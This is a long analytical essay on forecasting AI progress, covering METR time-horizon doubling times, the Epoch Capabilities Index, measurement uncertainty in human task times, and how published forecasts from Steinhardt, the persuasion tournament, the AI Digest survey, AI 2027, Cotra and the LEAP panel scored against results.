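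Almost every model scores near zero on the newest benchmarks, in the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. A forecast of when models will master a new test may therefore give too late a date, even if the trend in the index holds.

### The index's forecast from September 2024

Ho and colleagues extend the index by fitting a straight line through the capabilities of only those models that were the best of their time. The line rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. After three years, projections from the two ends of that interval differ by 0.66 units, more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

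They tested the method by extending the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, and the line slightly underestimated the frontier over the following year. They had deliberately picked the least favourable date they could, just as reasoning models were arriving. Every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The small error is a good result given such a large change in how developers build models, but it comes from a single forecast.

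Ho and colleagues also tested whether the trend had changed slope. They fitted two connected straight segments and estimated that they met in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. A forecast that kept using the old slope would have fallen another 0.34 units behind each year, almost the gap between o1 and GPT-5.

This method of finding bends gives many false alarms. In simulated data where progress never sped up, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The ratio of 1.95 also fell just short of the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues set. The bend would be weak evidence by itself, but METR's measurements, which come from different tests, point to a speed-up in the same year.

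### How METR turns task results into a time horizon

METR's original 170 tasks vary widely in length. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A long one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes about eight hours. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average.

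Kwa and colleagues ran each AI about eight times on each task, counted every run as a success or a failure, and fitted this curve:

log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, a typical ratio, so it fails one in five tasks that take a person 12 minutes. That implies a β of about 0.86, so the model would still complete 36% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

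Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend line through these horizons more than any single horizon. If the task set contains tasks that AIs find unusually hard for their length, every model's horizon is too short, but the slope stays nearly the same. The slope also changes little with the choice of success rate. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizons every 207.

### A doubling time that keeps getting shorter

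METR's first chart, published in March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). o3 lay further above the trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), a sign that growth might already be faster.

In January 2026, METR changed the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a set of 228 tasks, with 73 additions, 15 removals and 53 tasks that METR revised because their wording, scoring or estimated length needed correcting. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR measured 14 models again and compared the trends:

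| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes because METR had no new measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused the old ones. In the other rows, the doubling time falls by about a fifth. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Both changes made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so that the two lines measure slightly different things.

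The estimated doubling time depends even more on the starting year than on the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, it is 196 days for models since 2019 and less than half that for models since 2024. For models since 2023, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, so the seven-month average looks too slow for recent years. In the update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

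Estimates for short periods are much less certain, because one strong release at the end of a short record can change the estimated doubling time by months. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models for 2024 and 2025, and said they had little confidence in a trend fitted to those alone. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Both are well above METR's later estimate of 89 days for the two years together.

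Epoch AI's index offers a check on the acceleration, because it makes no use of human working times. Ho and colleagues found that the index predicts METR's horizons quite well, explaining 85% of the variation in their logarithms. Their conversion, where C is the model's capability, is:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's new estimates of 3.5 minutes and 3.6 hours. By the same conversion, the index's growth implies that task length doubled every 6.4 months before April 2024 and every 3.3 months afterwards. Kwa and colleagues had seen a possible change from seven months to four. The two measures cover many of the same models, so they aren't fully independent, but they use different tests and statistics. A quirk of METR's task set could not explain the speed-up in both, so progress very probably did accelerate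 in 2024.

A second acceleration may have followed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). The comparison period starts in March 2024, so this would be in addition to the earlier speed-up. Outsiders can't test the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

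### Checking the trend against Claude Mythos Preview

The predicted horizon depends on the choice of doubling time. On METR's new tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview came out about 13 months later. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon should have grown by a factor of 2^(13/7), or about 3.6.

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon after 13 months |
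|---|---|
| 7 months (models since 2019) | 3.6 hours |
| 131 days (models since 2023, new tasks) | 8 hours |
| 4 months (the possible faster trend of 2024) | 9.5 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024, new tasks) | 22 hours |

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The seven-month doubling trend clearly underpredicted this. Even if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, the top of its interval, the trend would have reached only 6.4 hours. A forecaster in early 2025 who extrapolated from the few most recent models instead of the six-year record would have come much closer.

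The result doesn't show which of the faster trends is right. Growth from 1 hour to 16 hours is four doublings, or one every 3.3 months, and the ends of the interval imply doubling times of 4.2 and 2.3 months. METR fitted the 131-day and 89-day trends in January 2026, when it already knew the results of most models from the intervening year, so only the 7-month and 4-month rows are close to real forecasts.

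### Whether the line is the start of an S-curve

In February 2026, critics of METR's chart argued that an S-curve fits the same data. This is hard to rule out because growth on an S-curve slows only slightly at first. On an S-curve with a ceiling K, the growth rate of the horizon h is the initial rate multiplied by (1 − h/K). With a ceiling of 100 hours, growth would be 99% of the initial rate at a one-hour horizon and 84% at 16 hours, which would lengthen a four-month doubling time to 4.8 months. METR's measurements are far too noisy to reveal such a small change, so an exponential and an S-curve could both fit the data well but give very different predictions for 2028. Owen found the same difficulty with benchmark scores, where it is hard to infer the later shape of the curve from early results.

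The data can rule out low ceilings on task length. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at the start of 2026, at 320 minutes. If the frontier had already passed the midpoint of an S-curve by then, the ceiling could be no higher than twice that, or 10.7 hours, and the doubling time should have been getting longer for some time. It has instead become shorter, and METR's central estimates for the next two Claude models it measured are above 10.7 hours, although their intervals extend below it.

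Unlike success on a benchmark, which can't exceed 100%, a time horizon may have no ceiling. Kwa and colleagues point out that a sufficiently general AI could technically have an infinite horizon, if its chance of success never fell below 50% however long the task. Growth would then have to become faster than exponential at some point. An S-curve is a reasonable guess when some input is about to run out, but the horizon data alone don't show when that might happen.

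### Whether human working time measures difficulty

METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of the time humans need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a flexible curve whose slope could vary. Their fuller model also estimates each task's own difficulty from which AIs solve it, and allows tasks from the same family to be harder or easier as a group.

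The difficulty of tasks for AI rose steadily with the time they take people over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain.

Models crossed the flat region at about the time the trend steepened. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 60, or about four doublings in two years. Three of the four were below 30 minutes, where small gains in ability lengthen the horizon a lot. Some of the fast growth after 2023 may therefore come from the choice of scale. The flat region can't explain the next four doublings, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview, which were all above it and took about 13 months. The index, which doesn't use human times, also sped up in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian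 don't dispute that the growth is exponential.

The human times are uncertain too. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it often comes from a few people and, for 29% of the tasks, from an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through to the final results. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable:

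- Including the uncertainty in human times widened their intervals by 14%.
- Taking account of people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, since a task that defeats some people is harder than the successful times suggest.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 raises the whole trend line on a logarithmic scale but doesn't change its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so it shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by roughly four months at the latest pace and eight months at the old one.

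An error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler gives one possible example, which METR's public data can't test. If METR gave the longer tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than the records suggest. If a correction doubled the length of 16-hour tasks but didn't change one-hour tasks, the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be five doublings instead of four, and the doubling time would fall from 3.3 months to 2.6.

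The doubling time is robust only to errors that affect all tasks alike, and Kwa and colleagues found a case where the errors were uneven. When they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using the benchmark's own estimates of how long each bug takes to fix, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. They found that the benchmark's estimates were too low, particularly for the easiest tasks, which shortened the horizons of weaker models and made progress look faster.

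### Running out of long tasks

A model's time horizon is easiest to measure when the model fails a good share of tasks of about that length. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks used to estimate the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. When a model solves most of them, the task length at which its fitted success rate falls to 50% is longer than nearly all the tasks tested, so the estimate depends on a few long tasks and the assumed shape of the curve. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the new set.

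The intervals have widened. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end was about four times the lower end. For Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is about 12 times the lower end, and the lower end equals the central estimate for Opus 4.5, so the measurement alone barely shows that the newer model was better. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally and describes the task set as nearly saturated.

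Adding longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically collected about four attempts per task. For a task that takes a month of working time (about 167 hours), four attempts would require 668 hours, more than a quarter of all the human work behind the original 170 tasks. As horizons grow, METR has to rely more on estimated task lengths, so an error that depends on task length becomes more likely in the part of the chart that matters most for forecasts.

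The November update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is far easier on tasks that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, than on tasks like these. A trend line fitted to checkable tasks may therefore be accurate for those tasks but badly overestimate progress on other kinds of work.

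### Shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes this argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 on how their models perform in the companies' own research work. He compares these figures with the time horizons implied by the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, converted into METR's units. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

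The conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September 2026. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so the companies' estimates were about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to researchers' need to build benchmarks from tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which are tidier than most real work.

Kwa and colleagues found partial support for this. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks. If the same is true of real work, time horizons are shorter there but double about as fast.

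Naam's ratios could be too large for several reasons. METR bases its task lengths on the times of skilled people who are new to the project, while employees know their own code. When Kwa and colleagues tested issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the companies' task lengths reflect how fast their own staff work, the same AI will appear to have a much shorter horizon.

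Naam also discusses the objection that some real work tasks are impossible, which could greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose a model's 80% horizon is a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, and 15% of a company's tasks can't be done, whatever their length, because, say, necessary information is missing. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the model must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. By METR's formula, this makes its 80% horizon five times shorter. If 19% of the tasks are impossible, the horizon becomes about 32 times shorter, which is nearly the whole gap that Naam found for OpenAI. Nobody has published the true share of impossible tasks, so this example shows only how sensitive the comparison is to that share.

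The conversion adds its own error, because Ho and colleagues fitted theirs to models with horizons of up to a few hours, and a figure such as 26.7 hours at 80% success is far outside that range. Naam also considers another possible objection, that Anthropic's models may be well ahead of the others. The comparison excludes Anthropic because it has published much less about its internal work.

The gap remains despite these objections. An employer cares whether the AI finishes the work as it comes, including the vague requests and missing files, and on that measure the companies' figures are better evidence than METR's chart. For forecasting, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's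 internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trends predict. If that continues for another year or two, METR's line will lose most of its value as a forecast of real work. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to establish that the gap is widening, particularly since the mix of work that staff give to AI may change as the models improve.

### How far ahead the lines are useful

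Kwa and colleagues used their trend to estimate when models would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Doubling every seven months gave a central estimate of mid-2029, and the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 gave dates around 2027. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 is 3.4 doublings short of one month. The frontier would reach one month in spring 2027 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven.

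Uncertainty about the present horizon matters almost as much over this distance. If Claude Mythos Preview's true horizon was 55 hours, a horizon doubling every 3.6 months would reach one month in autumn 2026. If it was 8.5 hours, that would happen in summer 2027. The doubling time matters more for distant targets, because an error in it adds up with every doubling, while an error in the starting point shifts all dates by the same amount. For a target ten doublings away, the two rates give dates almost three years apart.

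These trend lines have been useful guides over about a year, for software tasks that a computer can check. The index's forecast from September 2024 was slightly low, and the faster of the two METR trends available in early 2025 came reasonably close to the result 13 months later. Both times, forecasts based on the older and longer record were too low. Forecasters should probably give recent models extra weight, though a handful of models is too few to estimate the doubling time to within a month or two.

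Like other date-based forecasts, these trend lines can't predict a change of pace, whether from a shortage of compute or from AI systems speeding up research. A forecast of a one-month horizon will also be hard to check, because METR would need enough month-long tasks with reliable human completion times, and models that fail about half of them.

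## Forecasts published in advance and scored against results

Even a careful backtest involves some hindsight, but forecasters who publish before the outcome can't benefit from it. Most recorded forecasts about language models date from 2021 or later, and most come from people's judgement rather than a formula. They offer a way to check whether people predict AI progress better than simple trends do.

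### Steinhardt's forecasts for MATH and MMLU

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned an early set of forecasts in August 2021 and reviewed the results in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, predicted the best score on four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's own group had published two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH (the set of competition problems). The third tested video recognition, and the fourth tested whether image classifiers could withstand small changes designed to fool them.

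| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Resistance to misleading images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, and the MATH result was the bigger surprise. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the forecasters started, and they expected it to reach 52% in June 2025. By June 2022, it was already within 2 points of that figure.

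A trend line would have done no better than the forecast of 12.7%. The best MATH score stayed at about 7% until 30 June 2022, the last day that counted, when Google published a score of 50.3% for its Minerva model. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast would have been slightly too high. Model size was also a poor guide. MATH's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and had concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Google reached its score by training a large model further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, having it reason step by step, and taking the most common answer from many attempts.

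In July 2022 Steinhardt also published personal forecasts for June 2023, along with the reasoning behind them. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both close to the middle of Steinhardt's distributions (the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU). The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, because the MMLU result was again far above the range they had predicted. Their median forecast for MMLU in July had been 72.5%, and Steinhardt had objected at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

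On MATH, judgement clearly beat extrapolation. A straight line in log-odds through the scores of August 2021 and June 2022 predicts more than 90% for June 2023, over 20 points too high. Steinhardt instead listed the improvements that developers could plausibly make within a year and estimated what each would add. Afterwards, Steinhardt guessed how the actual gain of about 18 points had come about:

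| Source of the gain on MATH | Points |
|---|---|
| A bigger model | +5 |
| A better split of compute between size and data | +4 |
| More training data | +2 |
| Training on the model's own correct step-by-step solutions | +8 |
| Less mathematical text than Minerva | −1 |

By this account, 11 of the 18 points came from scaling up or from using compute better, as did nearly all of the gain on MMLU. Reasoning from compute therefore worked well that year. The breakdown is a rough guess, since OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's size or training data. Two questions are also a small sample for judging any forecaster.

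### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a much larger exercise. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change, and tried to persuade those who disagreed. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions.

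Four of the questions resolved by mid-2025 were about AI performance. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
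| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less surprised, but both groups had expected slower progress. Part of the experts' lead may have come from following the news. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the same time. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have heard of Minerva before they answered. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round, but not enough.

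Although experts led on the AI questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

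This comparison is weak evidence that trend lines predict AI progress well. It covers only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and many of the 38 had nothing to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change would have failed badly on the four AI outcomes.

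The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risks, so the results don't show whose views on AI's long-term future deserve more trust.

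### The 2025 survey and a trend model on the same benchmarks

By late 2024 forecasters had learned to expect fast progress. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts from 421 people on five benchmarks for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results. In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for January 2026 on three of those benchmarks, using the method that predicts Chatbot Arena Elo from release date and then converts Elo into a score. The two sets of forecasts let us compare human judgement with a formula on nearly the same questions.

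Cybench consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld tests everyday computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document. RE-Bench is METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 on RE-Bench matches the performance of the code supplied at the start, a score of 1 matches a strong human solution, and higher scores are possible.

| Benchmark | Best score in late 2024 | Survey median for end of 2025 | Trend model for January 2026 | Best score at end of 2025 |
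|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 87% (high elicitation) | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% (high elicitation) | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60, or 0.61 with o3 | 1.1 | 0.73 (low elicitation) | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | none | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | none | 40.7% |

Elicitation is the effort to get the best out of a model, for example with better tools, better prompts or several attempts per problem. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast low-elicitation scores of 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench. These forecasts are for agents using the team's own simple scaffold, so they can't be tested against the public records in the last column.

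The survey's median forecasts did well, with a typical error (RMSE) of 12 percentage points on the four benchmarks scored in percentages. Repeating the latest scores, including o3's, would have given an error of 35 points. The respondents also judged their uncertainty sensibly. About 130 to 150 of them gave 80% intervals for each benchmark, and between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the result.

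But the respondents were far from typical. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts may have been accurate because their enthusiasm about AI happened to fit events in 2025. However, Epoch AI found that respondents who held this view about 2030 predicted the benchmarks no better than the others did.

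While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% within two months of the benchmark's release. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. Epoch AI's analyst overestimated by more, expecting in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by December, and partly blames reading too much into o3's jump. The 24% was OpenAI's own measurement. Epoch AI's best measurement of o3 was about 19%, so the real starting point was lower than forecasters thought.

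The trend model was a little closer than the survey on the two benchmarks where both predicted the public record. It missed by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16 on Cybench, compared with 7 and 20 for the survey. On RE-Bench it was much worse, missing by 0.40 while the survey missed by 0.03. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their RE-Bench forecast might be too low because METR put little effort into elicitation when it collected the data. The size of the miss is also uncertain, because the result of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the seven problems.

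Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would match the human solution on RE-Bench. Their central date was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents matched it at least a year before the central date. This was within the interval, but the interval was too wide to be much use for planning.

Three results are too few to show whether this method is better than a survey, but they hint at where its errors come from. All three forecasts start from the same predicted Elo rating, so a rating that was too low would have made all three too low. The SWE-bench forecast was too high, which suggests that much of the error came from converting Elo into scores on particular benchmarks. A perfect forecast of general ability would not have removed that error.

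### AI 2027's projections for 2025

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. It predicted that in mid-2025 AI systems would score 65% on the OSWorld benchmark and 85% on SWE-bench Verified.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, a review from October 2025, concludes that both predictions came true about a month late. At the end of September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on OSWorld and 82% on SWE-bench Verified. A few days later, an agent built on GPT-5 scored 70% on OSWorld.

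Readers of the review raised two objections. First, the OSWorld scores come from a revised version of the benchmark, and the revision had raised one model's score from 28% to 36% and lowered another's from 38% to 31%. Second, Claude's 82% on SWE-bench Verified came from choosing the best of several parallel attempts. The AI Digest survey evidently didn't count that result, since its final score for the year was 80.9%. By that standard, the top score in December was still below the 85% projected for mid-2025.

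Even a month's delay matters more than it seems, because the projections were only four or five months old. One critic calculated that SWE-bench scores had risen by 2 points a month instead of the projected 3. If everything else in the scenario also ran a third slower, its most dramatic events would move from January 2027 to August 2027. The review's author accepts this calculation but doesn't consider the delay significant. The scenario's authors have said that it was faster than their median forecast, so they expected some delay.

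The scenario's projection for time horizons was much further off. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter replied that *AI 2027*'s line, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before, reached 4 hours by the end of the year. In April 2026 the longest measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours.

Some other forecasters had considered the prospect of very fast progress in 2025 because of larger training runs, and ryan_greenblatt had found the arguments for it reasonably compelling. A 50% horizon of 8 hours by August seemed possible if developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and got much larger training runs to work. Developers did both, and compute grew roughly as these arguments assumed. But GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, and the expected jump in ability didn't come within the year.

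*AI 2027* also overestimated training compute. Its fictional leading company had trained a public model with 10^27 FLOP by late 2025, twice as much as the largest real run known to Epoch AI. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Benchmark scores still came fairly close to the scenario's numbers, so a forecaster who started from its compute figures would have predicted the scores roughly correctly, but partly from compute estimates that were too high.

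Three members of the AI Futures Project also did well in the 2025 survey, finishing 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Compared with other participants, they did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred.

### Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon

Ajeya Cotra finished third in the same survey, despite overestimating nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. On 14 January 2026, Cotra published new forecasts on Planned Obsolescence. The longest 50% time horizon was then 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40 hours.

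The forecast was a compromise between two trends. Extending Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to the end of 2026 gives very different results depending on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | 50% horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (long-run trend) | 18 hours |
| 135 days (ryan_greenblatt's estimate for 2025) | 38 hours |
| 89 days (METR's estimate for models since 2024) | 110 hours |

Cotra started from the long-run trend and raised the result slightly in case the recent pace continued. METR didn't publish the 89-day estimate until two weeks later, with its new task set.

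On 5 March, seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra wrote that the January numbers already looked much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. In February METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That estimate was noisy, and Cotra also relied on the model's results on long tasks. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take people more than 8 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

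Cotra also had a reason to expect the trend itself to change. A month-long project can usually be divided among several workers, unlike a one-hour debugging job, which is nearly impossible to split. Once AI agents can reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, some might manage a larger project while others carry out its parts, and the time horizon could then rise very quickly. Cotra doubts this would work completely, because dividing a project cleanly is hard and people benefit from understanding the whole project.

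The January forecast was almost certainly too low. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November, the frontier time horizon would grow from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in the spring to roughly 90 hours by the end of December. Even from 8.5 hours, the low end of METR's interval, it would reach about 46 hours, which is above Cotra's 80th percentile.

It may never be possible to score Cotra's forecast exactly, because the METR tasks it referred to can't reliably measure horizons this long, and the November update uses a different set of tasks. The gap between 24 and 90 hours is larger than the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered possible, but a result of 50 hours would have been hard to distinguish from a correct forecast.

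Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index fared much better. The index stood at 154 and had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra predicted 169 for the end of 2026. That may also prove somewhat low. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September, and the same rate of growth would add about 5 points by the end of the year. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's internal version of the index, though the two scales may differ. Cotra extended the recent rate to forecast the index, but gave more weight to the six-year average when forecasting the time horizon, and missed by a wide margin there.

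### The expert panel's forecast, nearly overtaken in May

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record when the survey began was 1.5 hours.

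On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast and about 20 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months to go.

The panellists' median forecasts almost exactly match the old trend, in which the record doubles every seven months. At that rate, a record of 1.5 hours in April grows to about 3.4 hours by the end of December. With a four-month doubling time, it would grow to 6.4 hours. METR had first reported signs of faster growth more than a year before the panellists made their forecasts, though they may not have reached their answers by extrapolating the old trend.

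Other forecasters expected the faster pace to end. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January update, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, arguing that developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning unusually fast only while it took up a small share of their spending. In November, METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which still amounts to tenfold growth a year. The slowdown had therefore not appeared by then, though the prediction leaves another year for it.

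### Which errors a trend line would have prevented

Forecasters can underestimate progress because they ignore a trend or because the trend speeds up. Extrapolating corrects the first error but does little for the second. Three of the missed forecasts make it possible to roughly separate the two.

| Quantity | Forecast | Extended trend | Result | Share of the error that the trend removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
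| MMLU, June 2023 (Hypermind) | 72.5% | 77% | 86.4% | about a third |
| Cybench, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 62% | 66% | 82% | a fifth |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | $16 billion | $19 billion | $30.4 billion | about a fifth |

The MMLU trend is a straight line in log-odds from GPT-3's 44% in 2020 to 67.5% in June 2022. The Cybench trend is Pimpale and colleagues' model. Epoch AI read respondents' explanations for their Cybench forecasts and found that some had only remarked that the benchmark seemed hard, without extending the existing trend. Many also thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Both mistakes lowered the forecasts, but the forecast from a formula with neither mistake was still 16 points too low.

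Revenue is a similar case. The survey measured it as December's revenue multiplied by 12, and many respondents assumed it would double or triple in a year. They started from $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct starting point was about $6.4 billion, and tripling that gives $19 billion. Actual revenue grew 4.8-fold. A correct starting point would have helped a little, but most of the error came from revenue growing faster than before.

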